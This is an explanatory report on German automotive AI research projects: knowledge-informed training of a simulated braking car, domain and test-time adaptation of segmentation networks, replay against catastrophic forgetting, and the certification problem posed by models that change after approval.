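The researchers tried this on a simulated car that had to stop at least two metres from a stationary obstacle. The car learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. At first it could observe only its speed and the distance to the obstacle. It met this requirement on dry roads but hit the obstacle on wet and icy ones. The team then varied the friction during training and let the car observe it. They also trained one version that observed visibility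 and another that observed the speed of the surrounding traffic, both of which were only correlated with slippery roads.

| Additional information | Dry road | Wet road | Icy road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | passed | failed | failed |
| Friction, less than half the training | failed some runs | passed | passed over half the runs |
| Friction, full training | passed | passed | passed |
| Visibility | failed if visibility was poor | passed | failed if visibility was good |
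| Speed of other traffic | failed if traffic was slow | passed | failed if traffic was fast |

The last two rows matter most for conformity checks. Both versions passed the test for following their added knowledge, which was that braking distances change in poor visibility or slow traffic. A monitor that compared the car's behaviour with this knowledge would not have caught the car breaking the safety requirement on a clear but icy day, because the knowledge did not cover ice.

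The friction experiment succeeded, but it can't separate the benefit of knowledge from that of better data, because the new version received both more varied training and an additional measurement. The simulated car also evidently braked harder than a real one could on ice. With the friction coefficient of 0.2 that the team used for ice, tyres can slow a car by about 2 metres per second squared, so a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs roughly 230 metres to stop. The test runs included that speed and began 70 to 100 metres from the obstacle, yet the car passed them all. The experiment demonstrates the testing procedure well, but it is weak evidence about braking on real ice.

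### Safe AI Engineering

It is hard to show that later projects adopted KI Wissen's methods. The obvious candidate is Safe AI Engineering, the current project in the KI Familie. DLR's *When AI takes the wheel* (2025) describes it as building on the whole family, including KI Wissen, but doesn't name any method it adopted. Fraunhofer IKS mentions only KI Absicherung as its predecessor.

The subjects overlap. According to DLR's *Trustworthy autonomy*, the partners are testing a pedestrian detector in three use cases, from static scenes to complex moving traffic, and DLR is developing ways to monitor the system's uncertainty while it runs. Uncertainty estimation also appears in the conformity chapter of the KI Wissen survey and in fortiss's work for the project. But KI Absicherung worked on it too, so the overlap doesn't show where the idea came from.

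Fraunhofer IAIS is not a partner in Safe AI Engineering. DLR's *Project Safe AI Engineering* lists two Fraunhofer institutes, IKS and IESE (experimental software engineering). Eight of the 15 KI Wissen partners on the Automotive Agentur's list are taking part again, including Bosch, Valeo and AUMOVIO, formerly Continental's car-technology business. However, fortiss, e:fs and FOKUS are also missing, so several of the groups that worked most directly on adding knowledge to models are no longer involved.

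The partners planned to present their interim findings in Hanover on 16 September 2026. IAA Transportation's announcement, *Safe AI Engineering Midterm Event*, mentions talks and demonstrations but includes no results.

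## How did KI Delta Learning adapt models to new conditions?

The KI Delta Learning partners trained models on unlabelled images of new conditions, adjusted the models during use, and retrained them on new data mixed with a few old images. Their published experiments show clear gains. However, models retrained with old images still lose some of their earlier abilities, and adapting a model on the road makes it different from the version engineers tested.

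### The deltas and the cost of starting again

Many of the deltas that the University of Stuttgart lists concern the car's surroundings: the country, season, weather, time of day, and traffic scenario, from rural roads to complex city traffic. Others arise when a carmaker changes the sensors or when new types of vehicles, such as e-scooters and cargo bikes, appear over the long term. The last delta is progress in AI, such as better training strategies and more efficient networks.

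Each change repeats the labelling and computing costs described in the first section. Engineers have usually retrained models on the old and new data together, and the combined dataset can eventually become too large to store. Porsche describes the ideal as telling the system that everything stays the same except the stop sign, which is triangular in Japan.

### Learning from unlabelled images

Domain adaptation can avoid the cost of new labels. Andert, Niemeijer and colleagues (2022), in *AI as Key Technology for Pattern Recognition and Situational Awareness*, a set of slides from the project partner DLR, describe the procedure roughly as follows:

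1. Start with a model trained on labelled images, and collect unlabelled images from a new domain that overlaps with the old one.
2. Make the two sets of images look alike.
3. Adjust the network so that similar things in both domains produce similar internal features. Its predictions on the new images then serve as provisional labels, or "pseudo-labels".
4. Train on the pseudo-labels, produce better ones and repeat. This is "self-training".

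The slides show a model before and after it moved from Cityscapes to BDD, a collection of American driving scenes. They give no measurements.

*Introducing Intermediate Domains for Effective Self-Training during Test-Time* (2022) is a paper by three Stuttgart researchers, Marsden, Döbler and Yang, who acknowledge KI Delta Learning funding. They trained a segmentation network on simulated streets at noon in clear weather, then tested it on simulated drives in which conditions changed gradually. The "dynamic" drive mixes several cycles of daylight and weather, and the "highway" drive also leaves the city.

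They made old images resemble new ones through style transfer. A pre-trained network turns a labelled old image and an unlabelled new one into features, arranged in channels that each respond to a visual pattern. In each channel, the program gives the old image's values the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of the new image's:

changed value = σ_new × (old value − μ_old) ÷ σ_old + μ_new

Suppose a channel has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 in the daytime image, and a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in the night image. A daytime value of 5 then becomes 2 × (5 − 3) ÷ 1 + 10 = 14. A second network turns the changed features back into a picture of the same street with night-time colours. The daytime image's labels still apply because everything in the street is in the same place.

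The table gives the results as mean intersection over union (mIoU) in per cent. Intersection over union is the area where the prediction and the ground truth for a class overlap, divided by the area that either covers, and mIoU is its average over all classes.

| Method | Day to night | Clear to fog | Clear to rain | Dynamic | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 58.4 | 52.8 | 71.8 | 46.6 | 28.7 |
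| Self-training only | 63.2 | 54.1 | 74.4 | 50.3 | 33.2 |
| Style transfer only | 66.0 | 62.2 | 74.6 | 59.1 | 41.9 |
| Both | 66.7 | 61.6 | 74.7 | 60.3 | 44.8 |

Most of the gain came from style transfer, which trains on correct labels. Self-training can reinforce the model's own mistakes, and in fog it slightly worsened the combined result. A much simpler method beat self-training on three of the five drives. It only updated the averages used in batch normalisation, the step that rescales the network's features.

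Even the best results were well below the 78.4% that the model reached in clear weather. The training and test images came from the same simulator, so the experiment did not test the change from simulated to real streets.

### Adapting while the model is in use

Marsden and colleagues updated their network after every test image, which makes their method a form of test-time adaptation as well. It needs labelled training images on board the car. The same three researchers developed a method that can do without them, the "robust mean teacher", which Döbler, Marsden and Yang (2022), in *Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation*, also credit to the project. It works as follows:

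1. Make two copies of the trained model, a "student" and a "teacher".
2. Run both on the incoming images, and run the student on distorted versions too.
3. Adjust the student so that its answers move towards the teacher's and its features move towards the typical features of each class, which the engineers stored before deployment.
4. Move the teacher's parameters slightly towards the student's. The teacher is then a running average of past students, so a few bad images have little effect on it.
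5. Add the two models' scores to get the final answer.

The researchers also changed the loss. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the student stops learning from an image once its prediction matches the teacher's, even if both predictions have only 60% confidence. They added a second term with the roles of student and teacher reversed. For two classes, this term adds log(1/q − 1) to the slope of the loss, where q is the teacher's probability. The added slope is about −0.4 when q is 0.6 and −2.2 when q is 0.9, and a negative slope raises the student's confidence. This helps the model keep up with a slow change, but it raises confidence just as much when the student and teacher are both wrong.

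The team tested the method on image classification, not driving. On DomainNet-126, which contains photographs, clipart, paintings and sketches of 126 kinds of object, it reduced the average error from 45.3% to 34.7%. An existing method, AdaContrast, reached 34.9%, so the improvement over earlier work was only 0.2 percentage points on this dataset.

On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial noise, blur, fog and other corruptions, the unchanged model had an error rate of 82.0% at the highest severity. Adaptation reduced this to 59.8% when each corruption appeared at full strength, and to 41.5% when it built up gradually. The gradual result is encouraging for driving, since dusk falls gradually, but that test also gave the model many more images to adapt to.

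A car's camera delivers one image at a time, while the benchmarks supply large batches. Döbler and colleagues therefore tried keeping the most recent images in a buffer. The error on ImageNet-C was 59.9% with 32 images in the buffer and 72.0% with eight. Successive images of one street are also much more alike than a benchmark's photographs, which probably makes adaptation harder.

### Replaying a few old images

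Engineers who have labels for the new conditions can continue training the model, but it may then get worse at its old task, which researchers call "catastrophic forgetting". Tobias Kalb of Porsche Engineering encountered this with a network trained on images of American roads with wide horizons. After further training on German scenes, where clouds or buildings often hid the blue sky, the network had trouble recognising the sky in the American images. According to Porsche, a few dozen typical views of American highways were enough to correct this.

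With project funding, Kalb, Mauthe and Beyerer (2022) tested reusing old training images in *Improving Replay-Based Continual Semantic Segmentation with Smart Data Selection*. They trained a small segmentation network on the American dataset BDD100k and then on Cityscapes, mixing 64 stored BDD100k images into the second round. Their own selection method grouped the old images by the features the network computed for them and kept the image nearest the centre of each group.

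| Second round of training | mIoU on BDD100k (old) | mIoU on Cityscapes (new) |
|---|---|---|
| New images only | 29.6 | 67.0 |
| Plus 64 random old images | 44.0 | 68.4 |
| Plus 64 old images chosen by features | 45.5 | 69.0 |
| Plus the 64 old images with the highest loss | 25.4 | 66.4 |
| Both datasets together from the start | 57.2 | 65.0 |

Replaying 64 random old images closed about half of the gap between training only on new images and training on old and new images together. Choosing the images by their features added only 1.5 points. Replaying the images with the highest loss, most of which had wrong labels, gave worse results than replaying none.

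The team also tested adding new classes in stages, as engineers would for e-scooters. Trucks, buses and motorcycles appeared only in the second of three stages. Without replay, the final IoU was 17.5% for buses and zero for motorcycles. Replaying 64 varied images chosen to balance the classes raised these figures to 53.1% and 15.8%. The overall average also rose, but the figure for trains fell from 26.8% to 12.5%.

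In a later paper for the project, *Principles of Forgetting in Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2023), Kalb and Beyerer looked for the cause of forgetting. Their network reached an mIoU of 72.0% on Cityscapes, whose images show dry streets by day. Further training on labelled images of night, rain, snow or fog reduced its Cityscapes score by 26 to 33 points.

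To find where retraining had harmed the network, the researchers passed Cityscapes images through the first layers of the retrained network and the remaining layers of the original. The largest changes were in the early layers that respond to colour and texture. These changes also disrupted the averages used in batch normalisation. Recalculating the averages on old and new images, with every other parameter unchanged, recovered 19 of the 33 points lost after training on rain, but only 6 of the 28 lost after training on fog.

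The researchers then prepared the network better before any change of weather by pre-training it on a large image collection without using labels, distorting the colours and other properties of the Cityscapes images, and replacing the batch normalisation. The loss fell to between 7 and 11 points without any stored images. Plain replay still did better in the two conditions they compared, with losses of 5.6 points after night and 2.9 after rain.

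Kalb and Mauthe worked at Porsche Engineering. Beyerer worked at Fraunhofer IOSB and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, so a Fraunhofer researcher contributed to project-funded work, but not one from IAIS.

### The same problem in KI Wissen

The survey by Wörmann and colleagues has a chapter on knowledge transfer, which covers many of the same topics. None of its authors worked at IAIS. Florian Wasserrab and Niklas Keil of the consultancy Alexander Thamm wrote about transfer learning. Christian Wirth of Continental and Stefan Pilar von Pilchau of e:fs wrote about continual learning. Three fortiss researchers covered meta-learning, which trains a model to learn new tasks from few examples. Tino Werner of DLR covered active learning, in which the program selects the images for people to label.

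Wirth and Pilar von Pilchau define continual learning strictly, as allowing only changes that don't worsen performance on earlier tasks. One method they describe, elastic weight consolidation, estimates how much each parameter matters for the old task and penalises changes to the important ones. Another, gradient episodic memory, stores some old examples and checks each planned update against them. If the update points more than 90 degrees away from the direction that would improve performance on those examples, the method changes the update's direction.

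Kalb and Beyerer's results suggest that the first method, elastic weight consolidation, falls well short of the definition. With it, their network lost 18.0 points after training on night images and 21.2 after training on rain images, several times as much as with replay.

The survey also proposes continual learning as a way to build knowledge into a model. Engineers could first teach the model where a vehicle could physically go, then train it on recorded traffic. The model should then favour the usual paths without ruling out rare ones. This approach resembles the informed pre-training that IAIS researchers tested, which helped with unfamiliar handwriting even when training data were plentiful.

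### The results of March 2023

The partners presented their results on 9 March 2023. They had produced 90 papers, six of them from the University of Stuttgart's Institute of Signal Processing and System Theory, which had eight more in preparation. They had also built a labelled dataset to cover the project's deltas. It combined recorded drives with synthetic data, partly to protect privacy.

Besides test-time adaptation, the Stuttgart institute had developed methods for generating realistic street images, sharpening the output of cheap lidar sensors, and detecting objects with lidar and cameras together. The project also addressed the gap between powerful laboratory computers and the weaker hardware in a car. This gap matters for test-time adaptation because the car's computer has to train the model as well as run it.

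The university describes the approach as efficient but doesn't say how much money or labour it saved. In 2021, during the project, Joachim Schaper of Porsche Engineering forecast that delta learning could halve the human work in developing autonomous vehicles.

### When the model changes after approval

The safety argument developed in KI Absicherung relies on tests of a particular network. If the network's parameters change, the results apply only to the old version. With continual learning in the laboratory, engineers can repeat the tests before they release the update. Test-time adaptation changes the network while it is in use, so engineers can't repeat the tests first, and two cars that take different routes would end up with different models.

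Marsden and colleagues saw this happen when they tested Tent, an existing method that adjusts a network to make its predictions more confident, on a series of 15 image corruptions. By the last corruption, the adapted network's error had reached 90.4%, compared with 41.2% for the unchanged network.

*Test-Time Training for Semantic Segmentation with Output Contrastive Loss* (2023) reports a slower decline on real street images. Over ten rounds of fog, night, rain and snow, Tent's mIoU fell from 69.0% to 61.8% in fog and from 40.2% to 29.8% at night, while the unchanged model stayed at 69.1% and 40.3%. The paper's own method showed no such decline over the ten rounds, so the decline isn't inevitable. But a car on the road has no correct labels against which to measure a decline if one occurs.

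The University of Stuttgart says that "tested and validated development stages are retained" when the domain changes. This is a reasonable goal, but the models in Kalb's experiments retained only part of their earlier performance. The result for trains shows that performance on one class can drop seriously even when the average improves.

Engineers can also reset the model regularly. Döbler and colleagues object that resetting discards what the model has learned, which it may need if conditions keep getting worse. When they reset Tent after every update, it did no better than recalculating the batch-normalisation averages alone.

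A compromise is to restore the original model's knowledge during adaptation. In *Effective Restoration of Source Knowledge in Continual Test Time Adaptation* (2023), this raised Tent's average mIoU from 14.7% to 17.0% over ten rounds of bad weather. The experiment used a small network, and both scores are too low for driving. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) continues the work on tying an adapting model to its original, and cites a later method by Marsden, Döbler and Yang.

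These techniques limit how far a model drifts, but they don't replace the missing tests. An authority would need evidence about the updating procedure and every model it could plausibly produce before approving a car that learns on the road, and average accuracy on a benchmark doesn't provide that.

### NXT GEN AI METHODS

The economics ministry also funds the successor project, NXT GEN AI METHODS. The clearest available example of its work is a dataset that combines test-drive recordings with aerial photographs. *A Unified Benchmark for Aerial-Enhanced Autonomous Driving* (Lengerer, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2026) presents the dataset, which the project partly funded. It is mainly meant to help cars build detailed maps of the road as they drive. Over an area of 100 by 50 metres, adding aerial photographs to the camera images raised the average precision across 53 kinds of map element from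 6.2% to 14.3%.

The authors come from universities in Augsburg, Karlsruhe and Munich, the research centre FZI and the company Parallel Domain. None lists IAIS as an affiliation. This is only weak evidence that IAIS isn't taking part, because a single paper seldom involves every project partner.

One of the paper's experiments measured a delta directly. It used a model that locates a car by matching its camera images to aerial photographs. The model was first trained on KITTI, an older driving dataset. On the new recordings, it misplaced the car by 11.4 metres on average. Further training on the new data reduced the error to 4.6 metres.
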